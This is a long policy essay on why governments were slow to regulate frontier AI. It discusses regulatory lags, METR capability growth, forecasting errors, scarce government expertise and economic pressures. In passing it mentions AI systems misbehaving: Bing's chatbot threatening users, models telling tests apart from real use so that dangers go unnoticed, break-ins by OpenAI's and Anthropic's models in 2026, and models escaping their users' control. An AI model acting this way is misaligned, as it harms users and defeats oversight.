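The EU's range depends heavily on the starting point. The lower figure, 32.1 months, matches the time from ChatGPT's launch to 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began. The higher figure, 62.2 months, matches the time from the GPT-3 paper to the same date. Measured from GPT-4, the lag is less than 29 months. The author warns against concluding from the shorter lag that regulators sped up, since a single law covered several generations of models at once.

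The official dates for ChatGPT alone are easier to interpret.

| Binding measure | In force | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against OpenAI under the GDPR | 30 March 2023 | 4 |
| China's measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | 8.5 |
| US reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 | Early 2024 to January 2025 | About 14 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
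| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 37 |
| European Commission's power to enforce its duties | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| UK law on frontier models | None by October 2026 | More than 46 |

These measures were all binding but had little else in common. Italy's order concerned personal data, and China's measures mostly concerned what chatbots wrote. Counting only rules that made developers report on dangerous capabilities, the United States came first. It is also the only government on the list to have abolished such a rule, which is not reflected in the time to the first rule.

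### Counting documents and laws

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, taken from the AGORA database. It used scores that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given each document for its coverage of 24 risks. A document that mentioned a risk in a few sentences got a middling score. To get the top score, it had to describe specific measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

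No risk got the top score in more than half of the documents that mentioned it. The risks most closely connected with frontier models got it in an even smaller share.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 251 | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
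| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Harmful interactions between several AI systems | 9 | 1 |

Washington therefore wrote a great deal about AI in these six years, but only occasionally about what a developer should do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The study can't establish much more than that, because it mixes enacted laws with failed bills and counts a minor clause as much as an executive order. The researchers who chose Claude for the scoring had compared models with human reviewers on only six documents. Hung and colleagues also point out that AGORA leaves out most general laws, so a subject with little coverage may still be regulated. Banks, for example, already operate under extensive regulation that never mentions AI.

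In the study's one set of figures on speed, some enacted provisions took more than a year to get from proposal to law, and the slowest took 664 days. That provision, part of a bill on flood forecasting, set up a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and named AI as a possible topic. The next slowest, at 445 days, created AI training for government purchasing officials. Neither placed a duty on an AI developer, so the figures are weak evidence of how long a contested law on frontier models would take. They also leave out every bill that never passed, including most of the bills that would have regulated AI companies.

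Counts of laws have similar problems. Burges Salmon's *AI policy how are governments responding*, a law firm's summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other G20 member. South Korea was second with 17. The United States can rank first without a federal law on frontier models because of how the index counts. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) explains that the index searches for terms such as "machine learning" and counts each law once, whatever its importance.

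The totals also vary with the method. The AI Index found that American states passed 150 AI-related bills in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState, counts 144 laws from 1,208 bills in 2025, up from 99 laws in 2024. At the federal level, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, up from 25 in 2023. The counting rules can't explain increases this large. American officials can hardly be said to have ignored AI, but most of this activity did not concern the development of frontier models.

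### How far AI moved while the EU legislated

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began 1,564 days after the Commission proposed the Act. One way to judge that interval is by how much more capable the models became in the meantime.

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has a measure that suits the purpose. It gives AI agents a range of tasks, mainly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then works out the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. This is the agent's time horizon. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon of the leading models doubled roughly every 207 days, which gives:

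1,564 ÷ 207 ≈ 7.6 doublings, and 2^7.6 ≈ 190.

Growth by a factor of 190 would take models from ten-second tasks at the start of the period to half-hour tasks at the end. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pace using a stricter test of reliability. In one year, the programming tasks that agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour. METR has since estimated faster growth from 2024 onwards, so 190 may be too low.

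The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, which has no fixed relation to the harm the task could do, so a 190-fold increase doesn't mean that AI became 190 times more dangerous. Planning a month of deliveries takes much longer than explaining one difficult step in making a poison, but is less dangerous. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike most real work, and a model still fails half the time on tasks at its horizon. Whether a capability causes harm also depends on who has access to it, what safeguards the developer has added and how well potential victims have protected themselves.

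The calculation also exaggerates how outdated the law was, because legislators rewrote the Act before passing it. Negotiators settled the duties for general-purpose models on 8 December 2023. The duties began 603 days later, enough time for about three doublings, or a factor of about 7.5. The 258 days between ChatGPT's release and China's measures allow a little more than one doubling. Even a government that acts within a year will be regulating noticeably better models than the ones it studied.

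### Aircraft, telephones and reactors

By historical standards these waits were short. The forum post's author compares AI with three older technologies in the United States:

- Congress first regulated civil aviation 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and created a dedicated agency after 55.
- The Federal Communications Commission opened 58 years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone.
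- A law on nuclear energy followed the first reactor by four years, though a separate safety regulator took 33.

Changing the end points would change these figures as well. For example, Congress gave an existing agency some power over telephone companies in 1910, and using that date would cut the wait from 58 years to 34. The three industries also had very different relationships with the government. The government had built the first reactors itself, as part of a weapons programme, and needed little persuading that they were dangerous. Aircraft manufacturers asked for federal regulation because they thought few people would fly until aviation became safer.

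The larger problem with measuring the lag in years is that it doesn't account for how fast a technology spreads. When Congress acted on aviation in 1926, few Americans had ever been in an aeroplane. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT. A three-year wait for AI can therefore leave more people exposed than a twenty-year wait for aircraft did. AI regulation took few years to arrive but was slow relative to the number of people using AI, which is the more relevant measure for a law meant to protect them.

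### Whether "lag" is the right word

Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm object to measuring a lag at all. In The New Atlantis, they use the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff's term "law-lag narrative" for the idea that technology advances while lawmakers try to catch up. They find this idea in the economist Thorstein Veblen's work a century ago and in nearly every article about ChatGPT. They argue that it makes governments look like bystanders and hides decisions that governments made on purpose.

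Doezema and Frahm's main example is how governments sought advice. The EU's expert group on AI had 52 members, at least 26 of whom had ties to large technology companies, and a Google vice president co-chaired the American advisory committee. Such groups mostly produced voluntary principles. Doezema and Frahm also note that the Commission described its 2021 proposal as a way to give people the confidence to use AI. They say the proposal left out general-purpose models partly because of industry lobbying, which would make the omission partly a choice.

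The spending totals also cast doubt on their claim that the state created the technology. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investment in AI in the United States came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

But the objection to the word "lag" does not depend on who paid. The word implies that a government was trying to regulate, and some were not. Britain went 46 months without a frontier law, but for about 19 of those months it had Conservative ministers who had decided against one. The government in office for the remaining 27 had promised to legislate. In the United States, the reporting duty ended because President Trump cancelled it. Better procedures would not have changed the Conservatives' decision or Trump's, because neither resulted from officials failing to keep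 up.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Governments that did want rules struggled to know when they had learned enough to write them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data risks leaving the public unprotected.

They also give reasons to doubt that waiting will resolve the dilemma. Models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can more easily go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a result is awkward for a legislator because it falls well short of proving the danger exists, yet the companies thought it serious enough to change their products.

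In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should have strong evidence of risk before taking any "highly committal" measure. They proposed four steps: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much each risk adds to existing dangers, a list of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz similarly asked governments to keep the existing rules until they understood the marginal risk of AI, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions adds little risk if a search engine can find the same instructions.

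The reasoning is sound for expensive or irreversible measures. A ban on releasing certain models could waste years of a company's work and deprive the public of a useful product, and regulators who misjudged the danger might never find out. Governor Newsom used the same reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence favours whoever controls the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong, so outsiders could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to study. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is much harder to detect. And there are no data on an unprecedented disaster before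 it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that record had made engineers less attentive to warnings.

Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled statements, meant to be hard to tell apart, that call for more evidence before the government acts. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. Casper and colleagues add that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies, including Meta, that the article did not disclose.

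The demand for evidence about AI did resemble the tobacco industry's, but that does not show it was wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was disputing that finding. Nobody yet had comparable evidence about frontier models in 2024, as many critics of SB 1047 pointed out.

Casper and colleagues make a better argument by distinguishing substantive rules, which restrict what a company may build or sell, from process rules, which make it document its work, test its models and report problems. If officials know too little, that is a reason to delay substantive rules and adopt process rules, since the reports would supply the missing knowledge. Bommasani and his co-authors also supported testing and incident reporting, but didn't specify what regulators should do about them. The remaining disagreement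 is mostly about whether the state should compel companies to produce this information.

Experience since then favours compulsory reporting. Officials in Brussels learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press, even though the AI Act already required companies to report serious ones. They would probably have learned less under a purely voluntary system. Regulators who rely on what companies choose to submit also risk what *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American agencies, calls information capture. A regulated company can gain control over a decision by supplying more technical material than the agency can assess. Congress is open to the same influence. Of the 102 witnesses it heard on AI in 2025, Stanford HAI found that 37 percent came from industry, more than from any other group, and 15 percent from universities.

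### The case that regulation came too early

Anton Leicht complained that the first frontier AI bills aimed at systems that did not exist yet, such as models able to assist a large cyberattack or escape their users' control. He accepted that the risks were real, but objected that campaigners had to describe frightening scenarios to justify strict rules. He expected legislators to remember the scenarios, forget the careful qualifications, and be less inclined to believe the next warning when the disasters did not happen as soon as predicted.

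Writing in December 2024, Leicht thought this had already happened with biological weapons. Campaigners had led some officials to expect an urgent threat, and then studies suggested that then-current models gave little help. Within a year of his writing, companies were adding safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models gave significant help, so the warnings look more premature than false. But a politician who felt misled in 2024 may not have followed the later results.

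He also expected smaller accidents to raise awareness of AI risks before a catastrophe, giving campaigners a better moment to ask for binding rules. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 fit that description. They were serious enough to alarm governments and came before any disaster on the scale SB 1047 was meant to prevent. He acknowledged that his argument would be much weaker if dangerous abilities appeared suddenly, without such warnings.

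The same events show a drawback of waiting for the better moment. A government that begins to legislate after an accident will lack powers until the legislation is finished. The Commission could demand answers from both companies because legislators had written the duties in 2023, when the risk was still hypothetical. Britain had followed something close to Leicht's advice. It had a respected testing institute but no law, so its ministers could only promise to look at stronger protections.

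### Powers first, restrictions later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid restrictive rules for now and quickly build the staff, information and legal powers to impose them later. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

Like Leicht, they distrust rules that anticipate a technology. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which personal computers made largely obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But they also reject the view that the market can manage without regulation. Someone might reasonably have opposed strict rules for nuclear power stations, they point out, but nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes militarily important, the state will intervene sooner or later, and is likely to do so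 badly if it is unprepared.

Winter and Bullock list measures that they think would barely slow innovation:

- reporting duties for frontier developers
- protection for employees who report dangers
- legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute
- government testing of models before release, voluntary or mandatory
- standards for protecting model weights from theft

They would spend almost any amount of public money on this. They argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5 percent would justify the cost, because the change could rival the Industrial Revolution. That conclusion depends on a premise they don't defend, that AI this important has a real chance of arriving within ten years. A reader who thinks the chance is near zero has no reason to accept the spending. Some of the measures are also not as painless as they claim,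 since a mandatory test before release can delay a product in a market where rivals launch new models every few months.

The delay is hardest to excuse for the less burdensome measures on the list. Governments did not need a theory of which disaster would happen first to require reports of training runs, test results and accidents, and those reports would have been useful whether or not the models proved dangerous. The US government had such a requirement in force about 14 months after ChatGPT's release, so it was clearly feasible. The delay in setting strict limits on release is easier to excuse, because in 2023 nobody could say with confidence where the limits should be.

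The American experience also shows a gap in Winter and Bullock's plan. President Biden put much of what they recommend in place without a statute, and the reporting duty ended when the presidency changed hands. Powers meant to be ready for a crisis therefore need the legislature's backing. But a legislature that can't agree on rules for AI may find it just as hard to agree to let someone else write them.

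## Forecasts that were too low, scarce expertise and late warnings

Governments may have been slow to regulate frontier AI because they did not know what was coming. In 2021 and 2022 professional forecasters badly underestimated language models, and few officials had the training to judge the models for themselves. Many researchers who feared advanced AI also avoided legislators until 2023. Ignorance explains less of the delay after 2023, because the warnings were public and governments had endorsed some of them.

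### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest to predict AI performance on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. One, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Steinhardt recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each forecasting question.

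When the forecasters made their predictions, the best model solved 6.9 percent of the MATH problems. They expected a score of 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022, but Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the best model had reached 50.3 percent. They had not expected models to solve half the problems until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that prediction surprisingly bold. On MMLU, they expected 57.1 percent and the best model scored 68 percent. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely.

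Progress on the other two benchmarks was closer to the forecasts. Models improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool them. Their capabilities were therefore improving faster than the forecasters expected and their reliability more slowly, which was bad for safety.

Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty the forecasters could express, which accounts for part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose software did not have this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that models would score above 50.3 percent by 2026, and they did so in 2022. Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse, though he had no recorded predictions to prove it. When his group released MATH, at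 least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

A larger tournament in 2022 had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked 169 people about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later occurred, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

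| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across the 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member was more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

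The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately people answered the short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so officials could not have used these results to decide whom to believe about catastrophe.

Forecasts of test scores became more accurate once people had seen how fast the models were improving. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own predictions for the following June, and in *AI forecasting two years in* he found that both results fell well within his range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later graded forecasts for 2025 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for a test of extremely hard mathematics was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 percent, but the actual result was 72.6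 percent.

Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. A minister who consulted them at the start of 2025 would therefore have got a fairly good picture of the coming year, except in hacking, the field where OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused the most alarm in 2026.

### A minister's reason to wait

Researchers disagreed far more about when AI will match people at everything, which test scores don't show. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of scientists who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some participants when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question.

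| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Those for the fourth come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

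The date for all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The large shift shows that researchers had not expected what they saw, although nobody can yet say that 2060 was wrong. They had also erred in the other direction. Researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 narrower milestones from the 2016 survey.

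The wording of the question mattered almost as much as the year of the survey. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some participants for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. They gave others a fixed year and asked for the probability, which produced a combined answer of 34 years. The 2024 survey dated the end of human work to either 2042 or 2098, depending on the wording.

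Researchers were also divided about the danger. In 2023, 68 percent of those surveyed thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate of that chance rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the newer figure until September 2026. Only about 10 percent of the scientists AI Impacts invited responded, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably had too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less.

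This kind of disagreement makes waiting politically safer for a minister. If a new rule turns out to be unnecessary, companies will complain about its cost and can name the minister who introduced it. A minister who waits can cite a distinguished scientist who advised against acting. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. By 2023, Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun, then at Meta, dismissed the idea.

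As with the evidence dilemma, the disagreement is a better reason to delay an expensive restriction than to do nothing. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could not rule out that AI progress would plateau, slow, continue steadily or accelerate by 2030. Xavier recommends that governments stop looking for a single correct forecast and instead decide in advance which abilities or incidents would trigger stricter controls, then watch for them.

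By 2026 forecasters disagreed less about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when a model would complete 80 percent of software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters had previously been more cautious than the experts but now expected faster progress.

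### What developers know before release

Google published the 50.3 percent score on MATH on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. Its researchers had trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Had Google published a day later, the contest would have recorded a much lower score, although the model would have been just as capable. The forecasters, like almost every government, knew only what companies had chosen to announce.

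A developer learns about a model long before its customers do. It can test unfinished versions during training and sometimes predict the result before training begins. OpenAI estimated GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It then had the finished model for seven months before releasing it to the public.

According to Xavier, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* repeatedly points out this imbalance. Part of the problem is that many companies may stand between a model's developer and the people the model affects. A government department that buys an AI service from a contractor may not know who tested the underlying model or what they tested it for.

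Developers don't know everything about their models. In January 2022, a year and a half after GPT-3 became available, Google researchers showed that large models, including GPT-3, solved many more mathematics problems if the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. Independent testers can therefore discover things the developer has missed, as the British taskforce and its successor did. This is a reason for a state to run its own tests as well as requiring companies to report theirs.

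### Few experts in government

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology. The office had about 140 permanent staff at its peak and published long, neutral studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save roughly $20 million a year. Since then, members of Congress have relied on the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and outside witnesses, many of them from companies that Congress might regulate.

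The Office of Technology Assessment would have been useful had it still existed in 2023, when Chuck Schumer had to organise briefings and forums to teach senators the basics. But it might not have led to a law. Its studies often took more than a year, so a careful report on GPT-3 might have appeared just as GPT-4 replaced that model. Congress also had plenty of other advice by the end of 2024 and still had not voted on a bill for frontier models.

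Government departments have struggled to hire people who understand the models. Stanford's AI Index reported that about 65 percent of people who finished an AI doctorate in North America in 2021 went into industry, 28 percent stayed at universities, and fewer than 1 percent joined a government. A decade earlier, industry and universities had attracted roughly equal shares.

Low pay is one reason governments had few AI experts. In 2023 most American civil servants could not earn more than $183,500 a year, however scarce their skills. OpenAI had paid its research director more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was a small non-profit. Researchers also need large amounts of computing power to do original work on frontier models, and no government offered as much as the leading companies.

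Governments could overcome these obstacles. Britain hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind within months, although it advertised technical salaries of no more than about £145,000. Few other governments tried this, so their shortage of experts was partly a result of their priorities.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US government uses AI less than private companies do. It says a growing gap would make it harder for officials to oversee those companies or respond to a crisis. Forethought proposes more technical staff, a better-funded NIST, simpler purchasing rules, and emergency teams of outside experts who could join the government at short notice. Buying AI faster is also risky, because officials could put unsafe systems into important services or become dependent on the companies they are supposed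 to supervise.

### Why safety researchers avoided governments

The people most worried about advanced AI could have supplied some of the missing expertise, but before 2023 many of them did not try. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, criticised this habit from inside the field in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published three weeks after ChatGPT's release. She argued that people who feared someone would build a machine capable of destroying humanity should give at least some thought to the obvious option of trying to prevent its construction. Most of her colleagues were instead trying to work out how to build such a machine safely.

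In its summary of the essay, AI Impacts counts "18 or so reasons" people gave for dismissing the idea of a slowdown. Many believed it would only let China or less careful companies get ahead. Some expected regulation to be clumsy, or thought the many people involved could never agree to hold back. Others wanted to stay on good terms with researchers at the leading companies, whom they hoped to influence. If safety depended mainly on good ideas and people to carry them out, it made sense to work at the companies building the models.

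Grace thought none of these arguments was a good reason not to consider a slowdown. On the race, she argued that each side in an ordinary arms race gains by winning, but a country that builds an uncontrollable machine first may be destroyed by it along with everyone else. Whether racing is rational therefore depends on how likely the machine is to be safe, and a government that understood this might prefer to hold back. She also found it odd that her colleagues were willing to attempt enormously difficult technical research but gave up on politics as soon as it looked hard.

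An understandable fear of ridicule also played a part. British politicians had so far responded to the idea of superintelligent machines with scepticism or jokes about terminators, so a researcher who talked to ministers about extinction in 2020 risked losing their attention on every other subject.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, had concentrated for most of its history on the mathematics of safe AI. In January 2024, just over a year after ChatGPT's release, it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders now thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time, and wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards machines smarter than people.

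Campaigners who approached legislators found them easier to reach than the field had assumed. Akash Wasil held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, many arranged by cold email. In Britain, Leticia García Martínez of the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and found that very few knew much about AI or its risks. Campaigners have a reason to report that campaigning works, and politicians who accept a meeting are likely to be more interested than those who decline. Even so, the small number of informed politicians in 2025 suggests that earlier briefings would have had some effect.

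A few groups were active in AI policy before 2023. Researchers in Oxford had been working on AI governance for years, and in 2019 a foundation concerned about AI risk gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University to advise American officials on security and technology. But the centre mostly studied chips, talent and military competition, which were easier to raise in Washington than loss of control over a future model.

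### Present harms against future risks

When safety researchers did speak up, other AI researchers often argued against them. Timnit Gebru had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she wrote with Emily Bender and others. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that large language models reproduced prejudice from their training data and produced fluent text that people would mistake for understanding. It was one of the earliest public warnings specifically about these models, and it did not mention extinction.

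In March 2023 Gebru, Bender and two colleagues answered the open letter calling for a pause. They said that the letter distracted from present harms, and that talk of superhuman machines made the software sound like an independent force, which let the companies that built it avoid responsibility. Researchers concerned about catastrophe, by contrast, thought that focusing on existing products would leave governments unprepared for much more powerful ones.

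Many of the researchers' demands overlapped, although to an official this could look like a choice between two lists of problems. Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media, and the pause letter also called for ways to identify AI-generated content. The sharpest practical disagreement was over proposals to license the largest models.

Surveys also suggest that the division was less deep than it sounded. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, more than half of researchers thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many thought there was a real chance of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that five risks would still have more than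 a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These included weapons and cyberattacks, but also unemployment, environmental harm and the concentration of power. The study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these were not all predictions of mass death.

The dispute probably affected what officials heard. Trade unions and civil rights groups that might have supported rules for developers spent their effort criticising the Bletchley summit. But President Biden's order and the final EU AI Act each covered both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that reading warnings of extinction did not make participants less concerned about present harms.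 Officials might react differently from the public, but nobody has shown that the dispute delayed a particular law.

### Ignorance before and after 2023

Ignorance is a believable explanation for governments' slow response from 2020 to 2022, because ministers could hardly have been expected to foresee results that paid specialists had considered very unlikely. But the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper were public, and a government with a few people reading such papers would have had some warning. Ignorance was also not the only reason for inaction. In 2020 the White House told agencies not to hamper AI because it wanted growth and distrusted regulation, and a better forecast might not have changed that policy.

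By the end of 2023, the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration had made every government aware of the warnings. By then, lack of knowledge no longer seems to have been the main obstacle, because the best-informed governments were not the first to legislate. Britain knew more about frontier models than almost any other state but passed no law. The EU agreed on its duties for developers before its AI Office existed, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 although the state had no testing body of its own. The comparison is imperfect because the EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021 and could add the duties to an existing text.

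García Martínez's meetings suggest that most of Parliament still did not know what the British testing institute knew. Even people who had heard a warning could not always tell whether it was true. The companies' own tests for biological risks, for example, were inconclusive.

That uncertainty does little to explain what happened in the United States in 2025. President Trump cancelled the reporting duty, which had been one of the few ways for officials to learn what companies knew. Six months later, his administration acknowledged in its AI Action Plan that frontier models could threaten national security.

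## Growth, rivalry with China and lobbying

Officials who understood the risks of frontier AI could still decide that regulating it was a bad idea. Governments that held back usually cited economic growth or competition with China, while their critics often blamed lobbying by AI companies. In spring 2023, in The New Republic's *Congress Is Racing to Catch Up With Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Mark Warner argued that "the one thing we can't do is wait", as Congress had done with social media, but by December 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

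### AI as a remedy for weak productivity

Productivity, the value of what workers produce in an hour, has grown slowly in most rich countries since the 2008 financial crisis. Governments with ageing populations and large debts hope AI will raise it. A minister who shares this hope will see any rule that slows AI as a threat to wages and tax revenue.

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, made this case for Europe in a report to the European Commission in September 2024. In 1995 an hour of work in the EU had produced 95 percent as much as in the United States, but the figure had since fallen below 80 percent. Draghi blamed digital technology for most of the gap, because excluding the technology sector, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity for 20 years. He mainly proposed extra investment of €750 billion to €800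 billion a year, but he also criticised the burden of EU technology law, including the GDPR and the AI Act.

In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the Act's next rules on high-risk uses. Two months later the Commission proposed postponing them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London policy institute Chatham House, attributes the EU's change of emphasis to pressure from industry and fear of an American backlash, as well as to the desire for growth. The New York Times report of September 2026, based on interviews with more than 20 people, also mentioned worries about competition.

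However, the growth argument changed only part of the Act. The Commission postponed rules for products such as hiring software and medical devices, which affect many European businesses, but kept the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties mostly affect American companies, because few European companies train frontier models.

British ministers put growth first more openly. When prime minister Keir Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, his government suggested that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. He promised to "test and understand" AI before regulating it. That September Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States, and American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. Labour's promised law on frontier models made no progress in the same period. The delay fits Ritchie and colleagues'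 suggestion that ministers feared losing American money, though no minister has said so.

AI was supporting US economic growth before anyone could show that it had made most workers more productive. Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, calculated that investment in computer equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. He cautioned that other industries would probably have grown faster without the AI boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, and several later raised their plans.

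Share prices rose with this spending. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story from December 2026, President Trump regards the industry as an engine of the American stock market. Many Americans keep their retirement savings in shares, so a rule that made investors doubt the value of AI companies could quickly become unpopular. But the market came to depend this heavily on AI only after ChatGPT's release. In 2020, when the White House could point only to future benefits, it had already told agencies not to hamper AI.

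### How much growth would a rule cost?

Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to productivity. Chatham House quotes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate of around 0.5 percent in total over ten years. The British figure of 1.5 points a year would add up to about 16 percent over the same period, more than 30 times as much. Acemoglu's measure leaves out growth that comes from buying more equipment, but this omission explains only a small part of the difference.

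Delaying a new model for a few months of testing would cost the economy very little if Acemoglu is right. It would cost more if the more optimistic forecasts are right, but models able to transform whole industries would probably also be able to do more damage. A government that assumes AI will be powerful when it estimates the benefits must, to be consistent, assume the same when it estimates the risks.

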